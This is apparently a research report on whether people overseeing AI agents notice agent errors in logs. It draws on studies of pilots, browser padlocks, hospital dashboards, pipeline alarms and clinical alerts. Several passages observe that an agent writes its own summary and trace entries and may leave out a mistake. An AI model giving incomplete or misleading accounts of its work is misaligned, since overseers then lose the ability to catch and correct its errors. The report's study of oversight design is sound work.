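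The evidence is more mixed for rare events. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as a warning light coming on or another aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure, which fits the idea that people notice what they expect. But the difference came entirely from events outside the window. On the instrument panel, pilots missed 41% of events whether or not an earlier failure had put them on guard. The extended model's predictions correlated with the pooled miss rates at 0.73.

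People who oversee agents usually have less training than these pilots, less at stake, and no second person monitoring alongside them. But they can usually stop and read, which a pilot on approach cannot do.

### The padlock in the browser

Browser security signs are a test of whether ordinary users look at such displays. For years, web browsers showed a small padlock and "https" in the address when a connection was encrypted. A forged banking site might lack both, so a customer who checked for them before typing a password could avoid being robbed. Like an agent's log, these signs were always available and almost always normal.

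*Gathering evidence* (Whalen and Inkpen, 2005), a preliminary study, used an eye tracker to see which of these signs people noticed. Many looked at the padlock, but hardly anyone clicked it to see who owned the site, and people stopped looking for security information once they had logged in. The participants knew the study was about security, so they probably looked harder than they would have at home.

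In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) measured how 67 bank customers behaved during common online banking tasks as the researchers removed signs of safety one by one. Dhamija described the sequence in a talk with the same title. The https signs were missing at one login. At a later login, a picture that the customer had chosen earlier and was supposed to check before entering a password was also missing. Finally, a warning page replaced the bank's login page.

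Nobody withheld a password when the https signs disappeared. When the picture disappeared, 23 of the 25 participants who were using their own accounts still typed in their passwords. The warning page did better, though Kirlappos and Sasse, in *Security Education against Phishing*, note that 53% of participants tried to log in after seeing it. The clues always came in the same order, so the comparison isn't a clean one. Still, a page that stood in people's way stopped nearly half of them, while the missing padlock stopped none. (Habituation to warnings is a separate problem from never looking.)

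The missing picture was particularly hard to notice because nothing draws attention to an absence. The customer had to remember that the picture should have been there. Many agent errors are also omissions. In the tuna task, the agent never scrolled to the appetizer section, so the log had no entry for it. Overseers who read every line would have found nothing wrong unless they already knew which entry to expect.

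People overlook these displays partly because of their design. Sobey, Biddle and Patrick (2008) tested a new sign in the Firefox browser that showed whether a site's owner had passed a stricter identity check. None of their participants noticed it, but over half noticed an alternative that the researchers had designed. A better design can therefore get many more people to look at a passive display, and engineers have tried to achieve this in control rooms. But people may not understand the signs they notice. Kirlappos and Sasse say that users often don't know what security signs mean.

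### Who opened the dashboard

A dashboard behind a link is the closest match to a folded log, because researchers can tell exactly who opened it. Hospitals build many of these dashboards to show doctors how their work compares with their colleagues'.

*Internal Medicine Resident Engagement with a Laboratory Utilization Dashboard* (Kurtzman, Dine and colleagues, 2017) tracked how residents (doctors in training) used a dashboard at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The dashboard showed them how many routine blood tests they had ordered per patient each day, next to the average for the service, and they could click on a day to see the tests for each patient. Halfway through a two-week rotation, each of 80 residents received an e-mail with a link to the dashboard, a picture of their own graph and a few sentences giving the main figures. A reminder containing only the link followed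 24 hours later.

Of the 80 residents, 74% opened the e-mail and 21% opened the dashboard. Because the sample is small, the true dashboard rate for similar residents could be anywhere from about 14% to 31%. Half of those who opened the dashboard took more than 25 hours, so they opened it after the reminder. "We found that providers didn't use it as much as we expected," Kira Ryskina, the study's senior author, told the laboratory newsletter CLN Stat in *Dashboard dilemma*.

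Kurtzman and colleagues also held group discussions with 23 residents, and much of what they heard fits SEEV. One resident complained about the effort of logging into another screen from a phone and having to remember a password. Another had 5,900 unread messages. Residents also questioned the value of the numbers. They objected that two weeks was too short to mean anything and that the figures ignored how sick their patients were, and some said they didn't know what they would do differently after seeing them. The tracking data fit the expectancy part of the model. The e-mail told residents how far they were from the average, and each standard deviation of distance, in either direction, raised the odds of opening the dashboard by 48%, although the margin of error nearly included no effect.

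Not clicking wasn't necessarily neglect, because the e-mail already contained the main comparison. As one resident said, "I can read all this in an email". A person who reads an agent's summary without opening the log is making a similar choice. But the hospital's software had calculated the e-mail's figures from its own records, whereas an agent writes the summary of its own work and may leave out a mistake.

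Opening the dashboard had no clear effect on the number of tests ordered. Residents who opened it ordered 0.26 fewer tests per patient per day, but the plausible range ran from 0.77 fewer to 0.25 more. Residents also chose whether to open it, so those who did may already have been more careful.

Other dashboards have had more readers, at least by the readers' own account. In *Resident Perceptions of a Publicly Disclosed Daily Productivity Dashboard*, 13 of 43 emergency residents (30%) said they rarely or never looked at a daily dashboard that showed each resident's productivity to them and their colleagues. The other 70% looked at least sometimes, although none of the 43 thought it measured their productivity or quality of care very accurately. Residents may have overstated how often they looked, which a count of logins would have shown.

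### Dashboards that people used

Some projects got better results by no longer relying on people to visit the dashboard.

One approach is to go over the data in a regular meeting. *Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal Medicine Residents* describes a dashboard of residents' prescriptions that they could open at any time. A physician in charge of the project also went over the data with them at least once a week, so residents who never opened the dashboard would still have heard what was on it. They also had a weekly one-hour session in small groups on avoiding care that does patients little good. Such care fell significantly.

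In *Effect of audit and feedback with peer review*, a trial with Dutch family doctors, each doctor was handed a personal report on tests or prescriptions at the start of a group meeting, so everyone who attended had their report in front of them. The group then spent the session discussing the reports.

Another approach is to give the information to someone who needs it for a decision. *An Innovative Feedback Tool Leading to Improved Faculty Feedback* describes a dashboard of senior doctors' comments about residents, which the program's leaders and the committee that judges residents' progress used in their reviews. The share of senior doctors who filled in at least one evaluation rose from 18 of 52 to 45 of 56 after the new system arrived. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and it measures writing rather than reading, but the doctors had more reason to write comments that a committee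 was going to use.

The third is to send people the important figure. In *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department*, doctors received an e-mail twice a year with their own rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. Those who wanted the details could check a dashboard that was updated daily. Prescribing improved enough that the organizers widened the group they named as top performers from the best 10% to the best 25%.

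None of these projects shows which component mattered, because the weekly meetings came with teaching and comparison with peers, and the e-mails told doctors whether they were among the best. The results also don't show how many people opened the dashboards. In each project, though, somebody had a set time or a specific reason to look.

The same seems to be true of agents' logs. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed and the fly researchers read logs because their job was to debug or evaluate agents. A company could give people a similar reason to read the logs of ordinary work by having a named person go through two randomly chosen runs at a weekly team meeting. That would reveal recurring faults, but too late to stop most individual errors.

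### Opening rates for agent logs

Someone using an agent differs from pilots, bank customers and hospital residents. The user has just asked for the work, is often still at the screen, and may be curious about how it was done, so a log could get more use than the residents' laboratory dashboard did. But an agent's log can take half an hour to go through, while the dashboard took only a couple of minutes, according to one resident.

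Agent makers could answer this question with data their software can easily collect, starting with the share of runs in which the user opened any folded part of the log. About 700 randomly chosen runs from many different users would be enough to estimate a rate near 20% to within three percentage points. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions used a sample several hundred times larger.

A single overall rate would be hard to interpret, however. Suppose users opened the log in 100 of 1,000 runs, but in 80 of those only after the program had crashed. They would have opened it before any obvious sign of trouble in just 2% of runs. Useful figures would separate openings before and after a visible failure. They would also show whether users opened the entry containing the error, and whether people open logs less as they gain experience with an agent.

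Opening rates would still give only an upper limit on how often people read the log, and they wouldn't show whether a different design would do better. A developer could test that by randomly assigning users to a log that starts open or one that starts folded, with the same known errors planted in both groups' runs. If users with the open log caught no more of the errors, having to click to open the log was not what had kept people from finding them.

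## Can a better control-room display make operators notice trouble?

Control-room operators are paid to watch a screen, unlike most people who use agents. After an accident, investigators can reconstruct what the screen showed, minute by minute. Engineers have used these investigations to redesign alarms and displays, and a few researchers have tested whether the new designs help.

Most pipelines use SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition. Sensors along the line send pressures, flows and valve positions to a control room that may be hundreds of miles away, where a controller can start a pump or close a valve by computer. The controller typically has a diagram of the line, tables of current readings, trend screens that plot a reading over time, and a list of alarms. When a reading crosses a preset limit, an alarm sounds and a new entry appears on the list. Refineries and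 power plants have similar screens.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 13 accidents between 1992 and 2004 on pipelines carrying hazardous liquids. According to its report, *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), some aspect of the SCADA system made ten of them worse. The Board began the study because controllers kept missing leaks after signs of them appeared on the screen.

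### Two accidents with the evidence on screen

On July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several of its units. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady them. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but couldn't drain out. The excess spilled into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, one of the pipes broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

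In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that speed. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also criticizes the screens for not giving the operators an overview of the process. An overview might have exposed the false valve reading by showing that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

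The second accident involved far fewer alarms. In 2010, a controller in Edmonton, Canada, was shutting down an Enbridge oil pipeline for a planned ten-hour stop when the line ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs the 17 hours that followed.

At 5:58 p.m., three alarms appeared almost simultaneously. At least eight more followed within five minutes, including one from leak-detection software, which had calculated that a large volume of oil was missing. The controller, who had 29 years' experience, reported this alarm. By 6:05, the analyst responsible for the software had attributed it to column separation, in which a pocket of vapor forms in the pipe and splits the column of oil.

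Column separation and a rupture look similar on a SCADA screen. Both show low pressure, and when the pumps run, more oil goes in than comes out, because some of it is filling the gap or escaping. The controllers had often seen column separation when lines started or stopped, but few had ever seen a rupture. The leak alarm then cleared by itself, as it always does when the oil stops moving, and this reassured them even though the pressure reading at Marshall stayed at zero.

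The night-shift controller later said that nobody had mentioned the alarms. The shift started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and eight minutes later the leak alarm was back. A company rule required them to stop after ten minutes if they couldn't restore the column, but they pumped for about an hour, following an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The controller told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One of the two". With a supervisor's approval, they pumped for another half hour starting at 7:20.

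Enbridge learned of the rupture at 11:17 a.m., when a gas company employee called to report oil in a creek. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of it.

The alarms at Marshall got people's attention. The staff read the most important one and talked about its cause for hours, and the console highlighted the low pressures. In terms of the four steps between an error and its correction, the information was available and people looked at it, but they misunderstood it. They didn't check their explanation against other information in the system. The elevation profile would have shown them that column separation was unlikely around Marshall, and the old alarm records would have shown that leak alarms on this line were rare.

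On the next shift, a controller did look back at the pressure trend, saw the sudden drop and reported it immediately. Even then, a regional manager saw no need to send someone to walk the line. "We haven't had any phone calls," the manager said. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening, but nobody had passed this on to Enbridge.

### What the Safety Board had already found

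The Board had warned about many of these problems five years before Marshall. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the federal pipeline regulator, describes a 1996 leak near Gramercy, Louisiana. An alarm showed that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it. But it came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the controller didn't read it to the end. An hour later the same alarm appeared alone, and the controller understood it and acted.

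The Gramercy controller had also got used to seeing certain leak alarms when adjusting the line. The company was receiving 150 to 200 leak alarms a day, which it later cut to 60. Even 60 a day is about 22,000 a year. If the company had two real leaks a year and each set off ten alarms (invented figures), only about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine, so a controller who assumed every alarm was false would nearly always be right.

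The Board traces this problem to designers setting alarm limits low enough to catch virtually every real leak, which makes false alarms inevitable. Each false alarm seems minor compared with a spill, but after enough of them, controllers learn to guess which alarms are real.

More than a quarter of the companies the Board surveyed didn't rank their alarms by importance, and 26 of 78 control centers had no plan for reviewing them. At one site, the alarm labels were codes that helped the manager debug the software but meant little to the controller. The earliest SCADA screens were laid out to match the computer hardware instead of the pipeline. Passi and Singh make much the same complaint about agents' screens.

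Controllers also had little practice with leaks, because they learned mainly on the job and leaks are rare. Only 23 of 91 control centers had a simulator. Trainers reported that the hardest parts of training to understand were leak-detection tools and trend screens, which were the tools that mattered most at Marshall.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) acted on some of this in its rule *Pipeline Safety* (2009). The rule required companies to manage their alarms, train controllers and prevent fatigue, but the line at Marshall broke before the compliance deadlines.

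### Fewer alarms, each with something to do

Two documents guide most alarm redesigns. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users, explains how to design and manage alarms. ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. By this definition, a message that a pump has started as ordered is not an alarm and belongs in a log.

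Engineers apply the definition by going through a plant's alarms one at a time. For each, they write down what could cause it, what will happen if the operator ignores it, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. If an alarm requires no action, they remove it. Otherwise, they set its priority by how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would follow. The usual target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that a high-priority alarm remains unusual.

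Next, engineers deal with repeated alarms. If an alarm sounds when a tank is 90% full and clears as soon as the level drops below 90%, every ripple on the surface can set it off again. Making it clear only at 88% solves this. Engineers can also suppress alarms from equipment that is out of service and combine alarms that come from a single fault.

Finally, they measure how many alarms each operator still gets. EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks:

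| Situation | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarms |
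| First 10 minutes of an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

ISA-18.2 has similar figures. It treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most one operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

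If the two operators at Milford Haven had split their alarms evenly, each would have had 125 every ten minutes, above EEMUA's highest threshold. The 11 alarms at Marshall would barely count as a flood, so cutting their number would have helped less. But fewer false leak alarms in earlier years might have made the staff take the Marshall leak alarm more seriously.

The benchmarks come mostly from engineering judgment and surveys of plants, and they don't mark a point where people suddenly stop coping. A limit on alerts from agents would need its own evidence.

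Changing the alarms doesn't always make a measurable difference, either. In one simulator experiment, six two-person crews of nuclear operators each completed 16 trials with eight combinations of alarm features. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and the alarm features had few significant effects on the crews or the plant. But the crews were skilled and knew they were in a test, which left little room for a better design to help.

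### Screens on which only the abnormal stands out

An alarm goes off after a reading has crossed a limit, but a good display might let an operator see the problem coming. Many older screens made this difficult by using bright colors for normal conditions, such as green for every running pump and red for every stopped one. A red alarm was then harder to spot among a dozen red pumps that were supposed to be off. On its site visits, the NTSB also found cluttered screens, poor contrast, and color schemes that colorblind controllers couldn't read.

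The newer style, associated with a 2015 standard called ISA-101, uses gray for the background and normal equipment and saves strong colors for whatever needs attention. It also replaces bare numbers with small scales. An operator who reads a pressure of 312 has to remember that it should be between 400 and 500, but can see right away that a pointer is below a marked band.

The first level of these screens is an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, and the other levels show progressively more detail, from a single unit down to diagnostics for one piece of equipment. In the SEEV model, an overview raises the salience of an abnormal reading and reduces the effort of finding it.

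That effort is considerable on a computer screen, where operators can't see everything at once as they could on a wall of dials. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that when operators have to retrieve displays and arrange windows, they pay less attention to the plant and do worse at monitoring and controlling it.

In 2004, the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a Honeywell-led group of chemical and refining companies, suppliers and universities, tested its own version of these ideas. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006) reports that 21 operators at a North American ethylene plant volunteered to handle simulated upsets based on past incidents there. Ten used a traditional interface, with one window on each of eight screens. The other 11 used the ASM design, which showed several levels of detail at once, plotted important readings over time,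 reserved color for changes that mattered, and marked alarms on the diagrams.

| | Traditional display | ASM display |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Average time to deal with an event | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Events handled successfully | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most relevant to agents because it measures whether people notice something on a passive display before an alarm interrupts them. The difference is large, and operators with the new display also varied much less in how long they took.

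However, each group came from a different unit of the plant and used the interface it already worked with every day, so the operators weren't randomly assigned to a display. The scenarios were matched and the groups were reportedly equal in skill, but some of the difference could still have come from the units, their training or their teams. The article's author also worked for a consulting firm in the field. The ASM display changed many things at once, so the results can't show whether color, trends or easier navigation made the difference. Even with the better display, operators detected only about half of the events before an alarm.

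### Displays of what must add up

An alarm or a colored scale works only if someone has anticipated which reading might go wrong. In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design to help operators with faults that nobody has anticipated. Physical laws still hold during such faults, so a display can show the relationships that the laws impose, and a fault will appear as a broken relationship.

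The designer starts with the plant's purpose and works down to its parts. A pipeline's purpose is to deliver oil. The next level down covers the physical laws that govern the pipeline, such as the conservation of mass, followed by general functions such as pumping and storage, then the individual pumps and valves, and finally their location and appearance. Conventional screens mostly show the pumps and valves. An ecological display also shows the higher levels, so an operator can see that something is wrong with the flow of oil before knowing which part has failed.

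For a pipeline, the main relationship is

oil lost = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in the oil stored in the pipe

This could have helped at Marshall. Near the end of the first restart, the controller reported that oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour. If it had flowed at that rate for all 56 minutes since the start, about 370,000 gallons would have gone in. The terminal at the other end had received 71,062, so roughly 300,000 gallons were missing.

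Column separation could explain some of the missing oil, since oil was supposed to be filling the gap. But a shift lead had estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes, which at the same rate is 132,000 gallons, and more than twice that amount was missing. The flow was probably lower at first, while the controller was still starting pumps, but the pumping had gone on far longer than the estimated 20 minutes.

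The staff made part of this comparison by phone and stopped the pumps as a result, but they were not convinced that the pipe was leaking. A display could have plotted the volume of missing oil alongside the largest gap the pipe could plausibly contain. The missing volume would have exceeded that limit midway through the restart. One company in the NTSB survey already showed the volumes entering and leaving each segment together on one display, which let its controllers identify leaks quickly.

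Researchers have also tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators were markedly better at monitoring for unanticipated events with these displays than with conventional diagrams of the plant's equipment. The type of display made no difference on other kinds of tasks. The theory predicts this pattern, because procedures and alarms already cover the events that designers anticipated.

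### Operators who change their own displays

Designers can't foresee everything an operator will need to watch on a particular day. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, observed operators at two nuclear plants during normal operations. The operators had to monitor the plant amid many distractions, whereas the researchers had expected them to be spotting faint signs of trouble against a quiet background. Even on a good day, some alarms were on because of maintenance or a faulty sensor, and an operator had to know which ones mattered.

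The operators dealt with this by changing the control room. They left the door of one chart recorder open to remind themselves to watch it rather than the identical ones in the same row. They changed the limit on an alarm meant to warn of faults so that it would sound when a tank was nearly full. They also got rid of alarms that kept going off for no good reason. In each case, they used what they knew about that day's work to make one signal stand out or to reduce the distractions around it.

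*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a follow-up study in a more computerized plant, draws on about 88 hours with 11 operators. The operators adjusted how they worked to keep their workload manageable. The computer displays also required them to know more about the interface. For example, propping open a recorder's door is easier than finding the right menu to set a temporary alarm.

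People who oversee agents could use similar tools. Before starting a run, a user might pin a count of processed records to the top of the screen, or ask for an alert if the agent opens a certain folder. The software would have to make this very easy, or busy users wouldn't bother.

### Where agents differ from plants

All of these remedies depend on knowing what normal looks like. A pipeline has a fixed set of readings, and engineers know the usual range of each. But agents often do tasks that nobody has given them before. There is no normal number of tuna appetizers on a recipe site, or of pages an agent should visit to find them. Software can count an agent's tool calls, errors and spending and highlight unusual totals, but all of these totals could have looked ordinary in the runs that never reached the appetizer section.

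Some tasks do have quantities that must match. In the fly analysis, the number of flies used to compute the average should have equaled the number in the experiment. In the pizza order, the number of items in the cart should have equaled the number of additions recorded in the log. An ecological display for an agent could show such pairs side by side. But someone has to find a new check for each new kind of task, whereas engineers can write the mass balance for a pipeline once and use it for decades.

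Routine agent work is more like running a plant. An agent that processes invoices every night soon builds up a history. If it normally rejects between 2% and 5% of them and tonight it rejects 30%, a gray overview with that figure in orange would make the change obvious. The history helps less if the agent has been making the same mistake from the start, because the mistake will be part of what looks normal.

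The source of the readings matters as well. A pressure gauge measures the pipe directly, but many entries in an agent's trace are the agent's own descriptions of what it did. Instruments can be wrong too, as the valve reading at Milford Haven was, so it helps to compare readings that don't depend on each other. For the pizza order, the display should take its count from the cart in the browser, because the mistake was in the log.

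## Do alerts work when they are placed at the moment of decision? Evidence from medicine

In more than a hundred controlled trials, software that advises doctors as they make a decision has helped only a little on average. Doctors who prescribe drugs on a computer open a patient's record, make a decision and move on, whereas control-room operators watch a screen for hours. Hospital software can detect when a doctor is ordering a drug and show a warning during those few seconds, which should solve the problem of people not looking.

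### How an alert reaches a prescriber

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor wants to add an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. The doctor picks the antibiotic from a list, enters the dose and duration, and signs the order. During this process, the software searches a database for known interactions between the new drug and the patient's current drugs. If it finds one, an alert appears. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and the harm it could do, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

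The designer has to decide how forceful the alert should be. An interruptive alert is usually a pop-up window, while a passive one may be a line of colored text under the order. The alert can appear when the doctor opens the record, while they enter the order, or weeks later, when a new test result makes an old prescription unsafe. It can go to the prescriber or to a pharmacist, and it can include a button that makes the recommended change.

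Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) use three further terms in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. Advice is "push" if it appears in full without a click and "pull" if the doctor has to open it, as with the dashboards that few residents opened. An "ambush" is an alert unrelated to what the doctor is doing, such as a vaccination reminder that appears whenever anyone opens the record.

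### What trials found about placement

The best-known evidence for putting advice into the normal course of work comes from Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. They reviewed 70 studies of systems that advise clinicians about individual patients, and looked for features that the successful systems shared. The systems had significantly improved care in 68% of trials. Four features independently predicted success:

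- The advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's work.
- It recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient.
- It came at the time and place of the decision.
- A computer produced it.

Of 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved care. By subtraction, a little under half of the others did. Automatic delivery had by far the strongest statistical link with success. But this is a count of systems that worked, so a system that helps one patient in 50 can count the same as one that helps half of them.

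Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients and found that advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so the advice brought the figure to about 45%. Thirty of the trials also reported health outcomes, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median gain in those outcomes was 0.3 percentage points.

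The review included only on-screen advice that reached doctors while they were caring for the patient, in software they already used. The 5.8 points are therefore the average effect of advice that already came at roughly the right time and place. Individual results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that might explain the difference:

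| Feature of the system | Extra gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors must respond and record a reason | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Doctors can carry out the advice from the alert | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| Interruptive | 3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
| Push instead of pull | 2.4 | −3.5 to 8.2 |
| Designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |
| Designers considered users' workflow | 1.2 | −2.7 to 5.2 |
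| Ambush | −1.3 | −5.4 to 2.7 |

Only the first two intervals exclude zero, and the evidence for those two features is still weak. The figures compare different trials, which also differed in hospitals, drugs and doctors. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of the systems, so about one would probably look significant by chance. Neither of the two features remained in their final model, which considered several predictors together.

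*Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports that a separate analysis of 162 trials also found that systems were more likely to work if doctors had to give a reason for overriding them.

An average of 5.8 points doesn't distinguish between advice that doctors didn't read and advice they read but disagreed with. A 2022 review by Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used the advice. Average use in those studies was 34%, according to the passage that Healthcare Economist quotes.

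### Why doctors override most alerts

Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. Newer studies of drug interaction alerts found rates near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in one year. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts, all of which the software had rated very severe.

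Hospital staff don't spend long on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large health system in which inpatient staff got 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is enough time to recognize a familiar message but hardly enough to look up a test result.

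Yet many overrides are correct. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Doctors who do this are following the advice, although the log records an override. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified doing something before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or it didn't matter for that patient.

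This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If b is the share of orders with a real problem, d the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of sound orders that it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are genuine = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 1% of orders have a real problem, and the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound orders. Only about 8% of its alerts would then point to a real problem. To raise that share to half, the software could flag no more than about 0.9% of sound orders.

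*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) found a similar proportion in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts. They judged 28 of the alerts (7%) relevant to the patient and 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

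The second figure is high because nearly all of the doctors' appropriate responses were overrides of irrelevant alerts. Of the 28 relevant alerts, they heeded 13 (46%) and overrode 15. With so few cases, the true rate of heeding relevant alerts could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. In eight other cases, they wrongly changed a prescription because of an irrelevant alert. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which responses were appropriate. They also deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the proportions may not hold for other alerts.

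Park and colleagues also found that the software's log overstated how often doctors followed its advice. The log counted 182 of the sampled alerts as followed because the doctor had changed or deleted the order. The medical records showed that at least 155 of these were overrides, in which the doctor had typically ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

### The right moment and the right person

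*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) compared how doctors and nurse prescribers responded to the same alerts during ward rounds, when a team goes from bed to bed, and during desk work afterward. Two pharmacy students watched 18 staff on three cardiac wards of a London hospital and recorded 119 alerts. Staff overrode 80% of the alerts on ward rounds and 51% of those during desk work.

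Most of the difference came from an alert that prompted staff to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Staff overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds, compared with 6 out of 19 at other times. Interviews explained why. On rounds, a senior doctor decided on the treatment while a junior colleague typed the orders. The junior had no time to complete an assessment before the team reached the next bed, and normally did these assessments in the afternoon. The senior doctor often didn't know that an alert had appeared.

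The person who saw this alert was only entering a decision that somebody else had made, although an alert that appears during prescribing is usually described as coming at the moment of decision. Override rates for the other alert, a reminder to review antibiotics, differed less between the two settings, and the difference could have been due to chance. That reminder suited the teams' rounds, where they already reviewed drugs.

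The clot alert also caused errors. It came up for every drug, and the order didn't go through until someone completed the assessment or selected an override and gave a reason. One doctor who had entered a batch of orders forgot to respond to the alert for a patient's potassium, so the patient didn't get it. The doctor described "clicking without sometimes looking". Requiring a reason may have helped in the pooled trials, but here it added more clicks. The study was small and covered one specialty, and nobody judged whether each override was right for the patient.

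Alerts might work better if they go to a specialist instead of a busy prescriber. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the University of Michigan. Every morning, software checked existing prescriptions for blood thinners and flagged any that no longer followed the guidelines, for example because the patient had lost weight. The researchers randomly assigned prescribers either to receive these alerts in their electronic inbox or to have them sent to a pharmacist who specialized in these drugs and could ask the prescriber for a change.

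Of 388 messages, 26% of those sent to prescribers and 21% of those sent to pharmacists led to a change within a week, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A faulty software upgrade had reduced the number of messages, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Pharmacists did make more of the changes when a prescription was well outside the guidelines. Both groups often left a prescription alone if the patient was close to a cutoff, which could be another sensible reason not to follow an alert. Pharmacists spent about eight minutes on each message, so having them handle frequent alerts would be expensive.

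### Grouping alerts and removing pop-ups

An alert beside the drug it concerns is easy to connect with the problem, but it can break the doctor's concentration. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription* (Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues, 2016) compared this layout with one that collected alerts in a table at the bottom of the screen, where doctors could deal with them when they were ready. Nineteen doctors and three medical students in Geneva prescribed for fictional patients, using one layout for four cases and the other for four more, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The most severe and urgent alerts interrupted them in both layouts.

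With the table, participants finished a case in 117 seconds on average instead of 146. They spent 41% less time looking at alerts and switched less often between the alerts and the prescription. They rejected more alerts and opened fewer of them for details. They liked the table less, rating it 4.4 out of 7 compared with 5.3.

The number of prescriptions the participants corrected didn't change significantly, but 22 people are too few to rule out a difference that would matter in a hospital. Wipfli and colleagues didn't judge whether the final prescriptions were right. The participants worked faster and looked less, which could mean that they wasted less time on useless alerts or that they missed more useful ones.

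The Seoul hospital that Park and colleagues studied went further and stopped using pop-ups for its drug alerts. Instead, a message appears under the order as the doctor types, colored red, orange or blue by severity, and disappears if the doctor makes the recommended change. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate with a Minimally Interruptive Clinical Decision* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 18 months, when 993 doctors received 2.7 million of these messages and overrode 62%.

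That is low compared with other hospitals, and Cha and colleagues suggest the design may be the reason. But they had no comparison group with pop-ups, and they relied on the log, which Park and colleagues later found missed many overrides in the emergency department.

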